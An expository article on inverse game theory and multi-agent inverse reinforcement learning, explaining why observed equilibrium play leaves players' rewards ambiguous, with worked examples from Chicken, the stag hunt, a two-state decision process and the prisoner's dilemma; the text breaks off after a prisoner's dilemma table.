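# Ambiguity in inverse game theory: what equilibrium play reveals about the players' rewards

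## Games, rewards and the problem of reasoning backwards from play

Inverse game theory is the study of how to infer what players want from how they play. Game theorists usually do the reverse and predict behaviour from the players' payoffs. The inverse question arises when an observer can observe behaviour but cannot directly see the motives behind it, as with bids in an auction or the routes that competing airlines choose. The central difficulty is ambiguity, because many different payoffs can lead to the same play. Some of these payoffs would make it a different kind of game, in which two rivals look like partners.

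### One decision-maker

The simplest case has a single decision-maker and no opponents. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which has five ingredients:

- a set of states, the situations the decision-maker can be in;
- a set of actions;
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), the chance of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s;
- a reward function R(s, a), the number the decision-maker receives for taking action a in state s;
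- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward t steps away count γᵗ times as much as the same reward now.

With γ = 0.9, for instance, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about a third of its face value.

A policy is a rule, possibly random, for picking an action in each state. Its value from a starting state is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it brings, E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …]. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any state. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the model with a driver on a motorway who has to let another car merge. The driver's actions include braking and gentle acceleration, and one possible reward function gives +1 to an action that narrows the difference between the two cars' speeds near the junction and −1 to an action that widens it. The reward is whatever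 quantity the driver's choices can be understood as maximising, and it need not be money or anything the driver feels.

### Several players

A second player changes what "optimal" can mean, because how well an action turns out depends on what the other player does. In a one-shot game, each player chooses one action at the same time as the others, and a table lists every player's payoff for each combination of actions. There are no states, so a policy (game theorists usually say "strategy") is a probability for each action. A best reply is a policy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against the others' policies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, each a best reply to the others, so no player gains by deviating alone.

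John Nash defined the concept in 1950 and proved that every finite game has at least one such equilibrium if players may randomise. Game theorists have since treated it as the default account of how a game will go, as Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) note in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*.

The running example is the game of Chicken. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If only one swerves, that driver loses a little and the other wins a little. If neither swerves, they crash. The payoffs below come from *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2021). Each cell gives the row driver's payoff first and the column driver's second.

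| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **Row goes straight** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

To find the equilibria, let q be the probability that the column driver goes straight. Swerving then gives the row driver 0 × (1 − q) − 1 × q = −q on average, and going straight gives 1 × (1 − q) − 10 × q = 1 − 11q. The two are equal when 10q = 1, that is, at q = 0.1. The row driver's best reply is to go straight when q is below 0.1 and to swerve when it is above. At 0.1 the row driver is indifferent, so any mixture is a best reply. The game is symmetric, so the column driver faces the same threshold.

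The game has three equilibria, in which each driver's strategy is a best reply to the other's. In the first, the column driver always goes straight (q = 1), so the row driver does best to swerve, which in turn makes going straight best for the column driver. In the second, the roles are reversed. In the third, each driver goes straight with probability 0.1, which makes the other indifferent between going straight and swerving. They then crash in one meeting out of a hundred, and each gets −0.1 on average. There are no other equilibria, because a driver will randomise only when the opponent goes straight with probability exactly 0.1, so if one driver randomises, both must.

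In the mixed equilibrium, each driver's probabilities depend on the *other* driver's payoffs, which matters a good deal for reasoning backwards from play. Suppose a crash becomes far worse for the row driver alone, with a payoff of −1,000 instead of −10. In the new mixed equilibrium, the row driver still goes straight with probability 0.1, because that keeps the column driver indifferent. The column driver's probability of going straight falls from 0.1 to 0.001.

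Most strategic situations last longer than one move. A Markov game, also called a stochastic game, combines the game with the decision process. Every player acts in each state, and their joint action determines their rewards and the probability of each possible next state. Chicken becomes a Markov game if the drivers meet every day and a crash puts both cars in the garage for a month. Each driver must then weigh today's payoff against the meetings that a crash would rule out. According to *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, Lloyd Shapley introduced these games and proved that an equilibrium exists for two players with directly opposed interests, and Fink extended the proof to any number of players with any rewards. Equilibrium is defined as before, except that discounted sums of rewards replace single payoffs. If all the other players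 stick to their policies, the remaining player faces a one-player decision problem in which the opponents are part of the environment. A common shortcut for the inverse problem relies on this fact.

### Asking the question backwards

The inverse problem is to infer the players' rewards from their play. Machine learning researchers first formulated it for a single player. Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in 1998 as the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour, partly to model human and animal behaviour. Two years later, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Andrew Ng and Russell described all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal and gave three algorithms for choosing one. They had to choose because many reward functions fit the same policy, including a reward of zero everywhere, a difficulty they called degeneracy.

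In games, the question has had several names. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, called it the inverse equilibrium problem. They argued that the one-player methods could not capture strategic interaction, since those methods recover a single reward function and do not account for competitive or cooperative motives. In their version, the players are in a correlated equilibrium. For example, a traffic light might pick a combination of actions at random and show each driver only their own instruction. If no driver gains by disobeying while the others obey, the light's probabilities form a correlated equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players randomise independently. In Chicken, a fair coin toss between "row swerves, column goes straight" and the reverse is a correlated equilibrium, because each driver can tell from their own instruction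 what the other will do, and neither gains by disobeying. Each gets 0 on average, which is better than the −0.1 of the mixed equilibrium.

The name "inverse game theory" comes from Kuleshov and Schrijvers's *Inverse Game Theory* (2016), first presented in 2015. They asked which utilities could motivate a given equilibrium, and found that this is easier in one respect than computing a Nash equilibrium from known payoffs, which is intractable in general, even with two players. When the play is known, the requirement that no player gains by deviating becomes a list of linear inequalities in the unknown payoffs. For most of the compactly described games in the literature, a computer can find payoffs that satisfy these inequalities in a reasonable time. The problem becomes hard again (NP-hard) if the observer must also discover the structure of the game, such as which players affect which. These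 results concern finding some payoffs that fit the play, which may not be the players' own.

Researchers who work with Markov games mostly use the term multi-agent IRL. Lin, Adams and Beling (2018), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for General-sum Stochastic Games*, give two reasons it is harder than the one-player problem. The observer has to replace optimality with some notion of equilibrium, and there are several to choose from. Even after that choice, a game may have many equilibria, as Chicken does. In their example from finance, a trader in a market with a great many others can reasonably treat the rest as a random process. When a few large traders dominate the market, each has to think about how the others might respond, and a one-player model misses this.

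Economists had been asking a related question for decades. In the theory of revealed preference, which goes back to a 1938 paper by Paul Samuelson, a shopper who buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another reveals that they like the first at least as much. Each purchase adds an inequality that rules out some utility functions. The inequalities of an equilibrium work the same way, except that whether an action was worth choosing depends on what the opponents were doing.

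All of this work assumes that the players have reached an equilibrium, yet Milionis and colleagues proved that no adjustment process meeting a few minimal conditions can be relied on to bring players to a Nash equilibrium in every game. When the assumption is false, the inferred rewards explain the players' behaviour as equilibrium play, which is not how their actual rewards produced it.

### Why infer rewards at all

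An observer who only wants to reproduce the play can copy the policy without knowing the rewards. One reason to infer the rewards is to explain the play. A social scientist may want to know what motivates the participants in an experiment or, as Kuleshov and Schrijvers suggest, whether any utilities fit the data under a proposed model of the situation, since the model is wrong if none do.

The other reason is to predict behavior under new conditions. Arora and Doshi explain that a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless, while the reward function still applies and the observer can compute a new policy from it. Kuleshov and Schrijvers give the example of drivers who choose routes through a road network every day, with road closures that vary from day to day. Monday's routes don't show where the drivers will go on Tuesday if the closures change, but an observer who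 knows how the drivers value time and congestion can work it out.

In games, the opponents are part of the conditions that may change. Suppose a row driver in Chicken has always swerved against a column driver who always went straight, and now faces a new column driver who always swerves. A copy of the old policy would keep swerving and get 0, whereas a driver with the payoffs in the table would go straight and get +1. But perhaps this driver simply likes swerving, and would swerve against anyone. The prediction depends on which explanation is true, and the old meetings fit both equally well. Fu and colleagues regard this kind of prediction as one of the main benefits of inferring rewards over imitating behaviour, but they also warn that most inverse methods will do badly at it because of the ambiguity.

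### Identification and sampling error

The swerving driver is an example of a failure of identification. Two reward functions are observationally equivalent if, under the observer's assumptions about how people play, they imply the same data, so more data of the same kind cannot tell them apart. A reward function is identified when no other reward function under consideration is equivalent to it. Fu and colleagues state this as the condition that different reward parameters never share the same equilibrium behaviour. In games, one table of payoffs can have several equilibria, so it may not imply a single pattern of play. The observer therefore checks whether the recorded play is *an* equilibrium under each candidate reward function. The reward functions that pass this test make up the feasible set.

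Often an observer can at best identify payoffs up to changes that don't affect the players' choices. If the row driver's four payoffs all double and then all rise by 5, every comparison between swerving and going straight has the same result. An analyst who has determined everything else about the payoffs says they are identified up to scale and a constant.

Ambiguity about rewards is separate from sampling error. Suppose the observer already knows three of the row driver's payoffs (0, −1 and +1) and wants to find the fourth, the payoff from a crash, written as −c. If the drivers are in the equilibrium where row swerves and column goes straight, the observer can infer only that −1 is at least as good as −c, so c is at least 1. It could be 1.5, 10 or 1,000. Observing a million more meetings would not narrow this range, because the drivers would take the same two actions each time.

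Now suppose the drivers play the mixed equilibrium. The row driver is indifferent when −q = (1 − q) − cq, which gives q = 1/c, so the observer can calculate the crash cost from how often the *column* driver goes straight. The only difficulty is estimating this frequency. In 100 meetings the column driver might easily go straight 7 or 13 times instead of 10, which would put c at about 14 or about 8. In 10,000 meetings the count will typically fall within about 30 of 1,000, and the estimate of c between roughly 9.7 and 10.3. More data shrinks this error only because the observer already knows the other three payoffs. If all four were unknown, the frequency would give only one equation, which many payoff tables satisfy.

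Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) therefore stress, in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, that the problem is underdetermined even for an observer who knows the equilibrium exactly. They aim to estimate the whole set of feasible payoffs, and ask how many samples of play that requires.

The two problems can also overlap. *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* (Liu and Lin, 2026) considers a firm deciding whether to enter a market where a rival may be active. Suppose the firm would earn 3 if the rival is in and 1 if the rival is out, and the rival is in half the time. The average is 2, so a firm that earned 2 whatever the rival did would behave identically. Data from a period in which the rival entered more often would distinguish the two cases in principle. But if the rival entered only slightly more often, the difference in the firm's behaviour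 would be so small that only an enormous sample could reveal it.

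## Why one agent's behaviour does not fix its reward

Much of the ambiguity already exists with a single agent. Even if an observer knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the agent's exact policy in every state of a fixed environment, many reward functions are consistent with that policy.

A world with two states, s1 and s2, and two actions is enough to show this. "Stay" keeps the agent where it is, and "go" moves it to the other state. The discount factor is 0.9. The agent's true reward is 1 each time it stays in s2, and 0 otherwise. Its best policy is to go from s1 and then stay in s2 for ever. The value of a state, V(s), is the discounted total reward this policy earns from it, so V(s2) = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. From s1 the same rewards arrive one step later, so V(s1) = 0.9 × 10 = 9.

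### The zero reward and changes of scale

A reward of zero everywhere fits this behaviour, as it fits any other. To exclude it, the observer can assume that the agent sometimes takes each optimal action. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make this assumption for optimal agents. Under this assumption, if the agent never stays in s1, staying there must be strictly worse than going.

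Even under this assumption, optimal behaviour reveals nothing about how strongly the agent wants anything in absolute terms. A reward of one millionth for staying in s2 passes the test as well as a reward of 1 does, because changing the reward's scale affects no choice here, just as in Chicken.

### Potential shaping

A less obvious change of reward comes from work on training. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked how a designer could add rewards to guide a learning algorithm without changing which policy is best. Careless additions do change it. Klassen (2016), in a lecture on their paper titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 experiment that rewarded a learner for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The learner rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius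 of 20 to 50 metres.

The remedy is to derive the added reward from a function h that assigns a number to each state. The new reward is

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + h(s) − γ E[h(s′)],

where s′ is the next state and the expectation is over where action a may lead. This is potential shaping. (Ng and colleagues write it with a potential Φ of the opposite sign, so Φ = −h.) The agent collects h(s) for being in s and pays in advance, at the discounted price, for the h it will collect in the next state. Along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, … the additions sum to

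[h(s₀) − γh(s₁)] + γ[h(s₁) − γh(s₂)] + γ²[h(s₂) − γh(s₃)] + … = h(s₀).

Each payment cancels the next receipt, and only the starting state's h is left. Riding in circles earns nothing extra.

Because of the same cancellation, an observer cannot detect h. Let Q(s, a) be the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. Shaping turns Q(s, a) into Q(s, a) + h(s) for every action, so the difference between any two actions, Q(s, a) − Q(s, b), does not change. This holds for any policy the agent follows afterwards, so, as Klassen notes, near-optimal policies remain near-optimal too. In Liu and Lin's economic version, a subsidy that raises the payoff of every action in a state equally has no effect on choices there, provided the agent's expectations about the future already account for it.

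In the simplest case, h is constant. Setting h = −20 in both states of the two-state world lowers every reward by 20 − 0.9 × 20 = 2. Staying in s2 now brings −1 and everything else −2, and the agent behaves as before. The observer cannot tell whether the agent likes being in s2 or merely dislikes it less than the alternatives. This argument assumes that the agent cannot leave the two states. If it could move to a final state where nothing more happens, h would have to be zero there, and lowering all the other rewards by 2 might make leaving worthwhile.

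Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any change of reward other than potential shaping and positive rescaling produces the wrong behaviour in some environment. An observer who watches the agent in only one environment faces more ambiguity than this result suggests, because a candidate reward only has to fit the behaviour there.

### The full feasible set

Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, wrote down every reward function that fits an optimal policy in a known environment. It takes one rearrangement. Let V be the value function of the observed policy under some candidate reward R. By definition, Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)], and therefore

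R(s, a) = [Q(s, a) − V(s)] + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)].

The policy is optimal exactly when the bracket is zero for the actions the agent takes and zero or negative for the others. Calling the shortfall ζ(s, a), the feasible set consists of all rewards of the form

R(s, a) = −ζ(s, a) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)],

where ζ is zero for actions the agent takes and any non-negative number for actions it does not take, and V is any function of the state. The first term is a penalty for departing from the observed policy. The rest is potential shaping, with V in the role of h. If every penalty on an untaken action is strictly positive, the observed policy is the only optimal one.

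In the two-state world the observer has to find four rewards, and the formula has four free numbers: V(s1), V(s2), the penalty for staying in s1 and the penalty for going from s2. No reward is pinned down. The only information lies in the requirement that the two penalties are not negative, which amounts to two inequalities:

- R(s1, stay) ≤ 0.1 R(s1, go) + 0.9 R(s2, stay)
- R(s2, go) + 0.9 R(s1, go) ≤ 1.9 R(s2, stay)

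The first condition requires that moving to s2 and staying there be at least as good as staying in s1 forever. The second requires that staying in s2 for two steps be at least as good as going to s1 and back. The true reward satisfies these conditions with margins of 0.9 and 1.9, which are its two penalties. The zero reward satisfies both with no margin.

Even this assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in both states. Suppose the agent starts in s2 and never leaves, so its behaviour in s1 is never observed. Skalse and colleagues show that rewards in unvisited states are almost unconstrained, except that they must not give the agent a reason to go there. Staying in s1 could bring 1.1 per step, more than staying in s2. The value of s1 would then be 11, but moving there from s2 would bring only 0 + 0.9 × 11 = 9.9, less than the 10 from staying in s2, so the agent would still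 stay.

### A substitute reward that fails elsewhere

One member of the feasible set shows how harmful the ambiguity can be. We obtain it by shaping the true reward with h = −V, which subtracts the agent's own value function as a potential. The shaped reward for staying in s1 is 0 − 9 + 0.9 × 9 = −0.9, and the other three rewards are calculated in the same way.

| State and action | True reward | Q under true reward | Substitute reward | Q under substitute |
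|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1, stay | 0 | 8.1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| s1, go | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| s2, stay | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| s2, go | 0 | 8.1 | −1.9 | −1.9 |

Under both rewards, going beats staying by 0.9 in s1, and staying beats going by 1.9 in s2. The substitute is also convenient for training an agent. Its optimal value is zero in both states, so the agent can choose the action with the higher immediate reward without looking ahead. Klassen gives this as a reason to choose a potential close to the value function.

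If the two actions swap effects in s1 only, "stay" takes the agent to s2 and "go" leaves it in s1. Under the true reward, the agent should still get to s2, so it should now choose "stay" in s1. Under the substitute, "go" still brings 0 and "stay" still brings −0.9, and no later reward can make up the difference because none is above zero. An agent that optimises the substitute therefore chooses "go" and remains in s1 for ever, earning 0 under the true reward when it could have earned 9.

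This is consistent with the proof by Ng and colleagues that shaping is safe in every environment. In their version the reward depends on where the agent lands, so the −0.9 would be a penalty for remaining in s1, whichever action led to that. After the swap the penalty would fall on "go", and the agent would correctly choose "stay". In the substitute above, the −0.9 is a penalty for the action "stay" itself. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that within one fixed environment, rewards can be written in terms of states and actions alone without loss of generality. In the original two-state world the two versions give the same reward for everything that can happen, so no amount of observation could show whether the agent dislikes choosing "stay" or dislikes remaining in s1.

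Metelli and colleagues wanted rewards that carry over to a new environment, so they assumed that every reward that fits the behaviour in the first environment also fits the agent's behaviour in the second. They considered this assumption unavoidable in their setting, because seeing an agent take an action shows that the action is optimal but not how much worse the others are. The swapped world violates the assumption, and the observer could not tell this from the original data.

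### What noisy choice adds

An agent that sometimes takes worse actions reveals more about its reward than one that always takes the best action, if the observer knows how the probability of a mistake depends on the reward it loses. The usual model is entropy-regularised choice. At each step the agent receives its reward plus a bonus for unpredictability, equal to a temperature λ times the entropy of its policy in that state. The best policy then chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ), where Q now includes future bonuses. When λ is high the agent chooses almost at random, and as λ falls towards zero it approaches strict optimisation.

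With V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/λ), the policy π satisfies λ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Substituting Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] gives

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)].

This is the formula for the feasible set with the unknown penalty −ζ replaced by λ log π, which the observer can calculate from how often the agent takes each action. The rarer the action, the larger its penalty. Cao and colleagues proved that the only remaining ambiguity is the function V. For any choice of V, exactly one reward produces both V and the observed policy. Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The policy supplies n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves n unknowns, one for the value of V in each state.

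At temperature 1, an agent with the true reward in the two-state world goes from s1 66.5% of the time and stays in s2 84.4% of the time. From these frequencies the observer can work out that the two inequalities above hold with margins of exactly 0.9 and 1.9, so both become equations. That is a real gain, but two equations cannot determine four rewards. Setting V to zero, for instance, makes the reward equal to log π:

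- −1.09 for staying in s1 and −0.41 for going;
- −0.17 for staying in s2 and −1.86 for going.

This reward reproduces the noisy behaviour perfectly but, like the earlier substitute, gives the wrong prediction in the swapped world. It implies that the agent will still choose "go" in s1 66.5% of the time, whereas an agent with the true reward would choose "stay" that often.

Setting V to a constant treats the agent as if it cared only about the present step. According to Cao and colleagues, many inverse methods based on maximum entropy tacitly do this. Other methods fix V by adopting a convention about rewards, called a normalisation. A common one in economics sets the reward of one action to zero in every state. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the reward to be carried to a new environment is undefined until the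 analyst chooses a normalisation.

The choice of which action's reward to set to zero can matter a great deal. If the analyst sets the reward for "go" to zero in both states, the formula returns the true reward exactly, because the true reward for "go" is zero in both states. If the analyst sets "stay" to zero instead, the formula returns a reward of 9 for going from s1 and −10 for going from s2. The agent then appears to like moving to s2 and dislike moving back, but to get nothing from being there. Both rewards imply the same frequencies in the original world. In the swapped world, the second reward gives the agent 9 at every step for choosing "go" and remaining in s1.

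The gain from noise also depends on assumptions that the data may not support. If the temperature is unknown, the scale of the reward is unknown again, since doubling the rewards and the temperature together leaves the policy unchanged. Real people's choices also seldom follow the exponential rule exactly, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. If someone avoids an action out of habit or ignorance, the formula will imply that they dislike it. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that their guarantees for transferring a reward still hold when the assumed temperature is wrong, but with an additional error proportional to how far the demonstrator is from optimal under the assumed model.

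### Which uses the ambiguity affects

Whether this ambiguity is a problem depends on what the observer wants the reward for. Skalse and colleagues give a test that treats the data and the intended result as two functions of the reward. The ambiguity is harmless if the result is invariant to every change of reward that leaves the data unchanged.

Computing an optimal policy for the original environment passes this test. All the remaining candidate rewards have the same optimal policies, whether the observer watched a perfect optimiser that takes each optimal action at least sometimes or a noisy agent of the kind just described. In the two-state world, the observer can therefore use either the true reward or the substitute without knowing which is which.

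Optimal behaviour is not enough to predict noisy behaviour. How often a noisy agent takes each action depends on the size of the penalties, and optimal play shows only that the penalties are not negative. For example, an agent with the true reward and an agent with a hundredth of it act alike if both optimise perfectly. At temperature 1, the first stays in s2 84.4% of the time, while the second chooses almost at random. In the other direction, an observer who knows the noisy frequencies and the temperature can work out which actions are optimal.

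Skalse and colleagues are most pessimistic about moving to a new environment. They let the reward depend on the next state as well as on the state and action, which creates a further ambiguity. In the original two-state world, "stay" never takes the agent from s1 to s2, so the observer could assign any reward to that event without contradicting the data. After the swap, "stay" does take the agent from s1 to s2. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's transition probabilities differ between the old and new environments, then for any value one chooses, some reward fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives the action that expected reward in the new environment.

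When rewards depend only on state and action, this extra freedom disappears and a learned reward is more likely to carry over to a new environment, though the swapped world shows that shaping alone can still prevent this. For noisy agents, Villin and colleagues describe the undetectable changes as directions in the space of reward functions along which the agent's policy does not change. Demonstrations in a sufficiently different environment can reduce the uncertainty along those directions. A reward learned in one environment carries over to another only to the extent that behaviour in the new one depends on the parts of the reward that behaviour in the old one revealed.

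## The set of payoffs that fit an observed equilibrium

In a game, an observer also learns little about how a player would rank the available actions if the opponents behaved differently, because the player's action only had to do well against what the opponents actually did.

### The inequalities of an equilibrium

Take a one-shot game with two players, and suppose the observer knows exactly how often each player takes each action. Let u(a, b) be the row player's payoff when row chooses a and column chooses b, and let y(b) be the probability that column chooses b. A table of payoffs fits the row player's behaviour if, for every action a that row sometimes takes and every alternative a′,

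Σ_b y(b) u(a, b) ≥ Σ_b y(b) u(a′, b).

Every action that row takes must do at least as well, on average against column's actual play, as any other action available to row. Column's payoffs must satisfy the same condition with the roles exchanged. The feasible set contains every pair of payoff tables that meets both conditions. If row mixes between two actions, each must do at least as well as the other, so their average payoffs must be equal. Barbara and colleagues therefore describe the set with equations for the actions a player takes and inequalities for those the player never takes.

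Each of these conditions involves only one player's payoffs, so the observer can combine any table that fits row's behaviour with any table that fits column's. Whether the players are rivals or partners depends on how their tables relate, and the equilibrium conditions don't restrict that relation. To restrict it, the observer has to add an assumption, such as that one player's gain always equals the other's loss.

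An observed equilibrium also puts few conditions on the payoffs. If a player has k actions, their payoffs have to satisfy k − 1 independent conditions, however many actions the opponent has. When both players have ten actions, each player's 100 payoffs have to satisfy nine conditions. In a game with ten players and two actions each, every player has 1,024 payoffs, one for each combination of actions, and these have to satisfy only one condition.

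### Two equilibria of Chicken

Suppose the drivers in Chicken play the equilibrium in which row swerves and column goes straight. The observer learns two things:

- Against a column driver who goes straight, row does at least as well by swerving as by going straight. In the true payoffs, −1 ≥ −10.
- Against a row driver who swerves, column does at least as well by going straight as by swerving. In the true payoffs, 1 ≥ 0.

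These two inequalities involve only four of the eight payoffs. Row's two payoffs when column swerves and column's two payoffs when row goes straight appear in neither, so they could take any value and the observed outcome would still be an equilibrium.

The mixed equilibrium, in which each driver goes straight a tenth of the time, involves all eight payoffs. Let d₁ be the row driver's gain from swerving rather than going straight when column swerves, and d₂ the same gain when column goes straight. In the true game d₁ = 0 − 1 = −1 and d₂ = −1 − (−10) = 9. Row is willing to mix only if the two options are equally good on average, so the observer learns that

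0.9 d₁ + 0.1 d₂ = 0.

The true values satisfy this equation, but so does every other pair in which d₂ is −9 times d₁.

| d₁ | d₂ | What the row driver wants |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 9 | To do the opposite of the other driver, as in Chicken |
| 1 | −9 | To do the same as the other driver, as in a coordination game |
| 0 | 0 | Nothing in particular: the driver is always indifferent |

The first two rows give opposite predictions once the column driver's strategy changes. If the column driver starts going straight a fifth of the time, a row driver with Chicken payoffs gains 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 9 = 1 on average by swerving, and so should always swerve. A row driver with coordination payoffs loses 1 on average by swerving and should always go straight.

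The same three possibilities exist for the column driver, independently of row's. If both have coordination payoffs, the pure equilibria are the two outcomes in which they do the same thing, including the crash. If row wants to differ and column wants to match, no pure equilibrium exists, because in every outcome one driver would gain by switching. All of these games have the observed mixed equilibrium.

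Neither of these equilibria rules out all the payoffs that the other does. The pure one requires d₂ ≥ 0, which excludes the coordination payoffs for row that the mixed one allows. But it leaves d₁ free, so row may be a player who would swerve whatever column does.

The coin toss from the discussion of correlated equilibrium reveals more about the payoffs because it shows how each driver responds to both of the other's actions. Observing several different equilibria might do the same. Under the coin toss, row must be willing to swerve when column goes straight and to go straight when column swerves, which requires d₂ ≥ 0 and d₁ ≤ 0, and column must satisfy the same two conditions. These conditions rule out coordination payoffs for either driver, but not complete indifference.

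### Games that last longer than one move

Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the feasible set for Markov games. A collection of reward functions, one per player, belongs to the set if the observed policies are a Nash equilibrium under those rewards from every starting state. The definition uses ≥, so a player's deviation may do as well as the observed policy, but not better. Their earlier preprint printed a strict inequality, which no mixed equilibrium could satisfy, because players who mix are indifferent between the actions they mix.

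When every player always takes the same action in a given state, one can write the set out explicitly, much as for a single agent. Let b stand for the actions of everyone except the player in question. If b is what the opponents actually do in state s, then

R(s, a, b) = −ζ(s, a) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)],

where ζ and V are the same penalty and free function of the state as in the single-agent formula. If b is anything else, R(s, a, b) can be any number. Only the player in question is deviating, so the opponents never do anything but b, and rewards for other cases never enter the calculation.

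Freihaut and Ramponi's published formula is narrower because it sets the rewards in those other cases to V(s) − γ E[V(s′)], which their definition does not require. Their stag hunt example leaves those rewards free.

### The stag hunt

Two hunters each choose whether to hunt a stag or a hare. Catching the stag takes both of them, but either can catch a hare alone. The table below gives typical payoffs for this game, followed by two other payoff functions that Freihaut and Ramponi use to show what can go wrong. The first hunter's payoff is listed first.

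| First hunter, second hunter | Stag hunt | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag, stag | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Stag, hare | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Hare, stag | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Hare, hare | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Suppose the observer sees both hunters go after the stag. The payoffs fit this observation if neither hunter would do better by switching to hare while the other stays with the stag. All three columns meet this condition.

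They are still different games. In the stag hunt, hunting hare together is also an equilibrium, because a hunter who switched to stag alone would get nothing. Under candidate A it is not an equilibrium, because stag is the better choice whatever the other hunter does. This removes the problem of trusting one's partner, which is the point of the stag hunt.

Candidate B also removes the hare equilibrium and adds two new ones, in which one hunter goes after the stag alone and gets −1 while the other hunts hare and gets 2. The game now resembles Chicken, with hunting hare corresponding to going straight. Neither new outcome is stable in the true stag hunt, because the lone stag hunter would switch to hare.

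But candidate B depends on a tie: a hunter whose partner goes for the stag gets 2 whether they hunt stag or hare. If the observer requires both hunters to strictly prefer the stag in the observed equilibrium, the two new equilibria are impossible, because each needs a hunter who is willing to hunt hare while the other pursues the stag. An observer could therefore dismiss candidate B as a product of the weak inequality.

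The problem remains even if ties are excluded. Suppose candidate A gives the true payoffs but the observer infers the stag hunt. Under either set of payoffs, both hunters strictly prefer the stag in the observed equilibrium. But the inferred game has a second equilibrium, in which both hunt hare, and a planner who computes an equilibrium may find that one. The hunters would then each get −1 under their true payoffs instead of the 2 they could have had.

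### Why this is worse than with one agent

With a single agent, two optimal policies under the same reward function always have the same value from every state, so it doesn't matter which one the observer saw or which one a computer returns when it solves the problem again. If the inferred reward makes the observed policy the only optimal one, solving the original problem with that reward gives back the observed policy.

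Equilibria of the same game can have different values. The row driver in Chicken gets −1, +1 or −0.1 depending on which of the three equilibria the drivers play, and the hunters in the stag hunt each get 2 in one pure equilibrium and 1 in the other. Even if the inferred payoffs make the observed equilibrium strictly stable, the inferred game may have other equilibria, and solving it may give one of those instead. The inferred payoffs can therefore lead to an outcome with a different value even in the original environment, whereas for a single agent this problem starts when the environment changes.

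Because a game has no single best value, Freihaut and Ramponi evaluate inferred rewards by the Nash gap of the policies that an algorithm computes from them. The Nash gap is the most that any one player could gain, under the true rewards, by deviating alone. It is zero exactly when the computed policies are an equilibrium of the true game.

They then construct a game in which the gap is large. Two players each choose one of two actions at the start. If they match, each receives 2 or 3 immediately and 1 at every later step. If they don't match, they never receive anything. The observer sees both choose the first action. One reward function that fits this behaviour also pays 1 per step after a mismatch, and under it the two mismatches become equilibria. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, players who followed one of these equilibria would earn nothing under the original rewards, while either could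 have earned 11 or 12 by switching actions. As γ approaches 1, the loss grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), as fast as any loss can when rewards are bounded.

The construction shows how bad the outcome can be, but it gives little information about how often an algorithm would select such rewards. Like candidate B, it relies on a tie. Still, an algorithm that only checks whether the observed play is an equilibrium would not rule these rewards out.

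### What no play of the game can reveal

An observer could resolve some of the ambiguity left by one equilibrium by seeing the players behave differently. For example, seeing how a hunter responds to a partner who hunts hare would let the observer tell the stag hunt from candidate A. But some ambiguity would remain even if the observer saw a player's best replies to every strategy an opponent could play.

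In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players each cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. We can then subtract either 3 or 5 from a player's payoff whenever the *other* player cooperates.

| Row, column | Original | After subtracting 3 | After subtracting 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
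| Cooperate, defect | 0, 5 | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | 2, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

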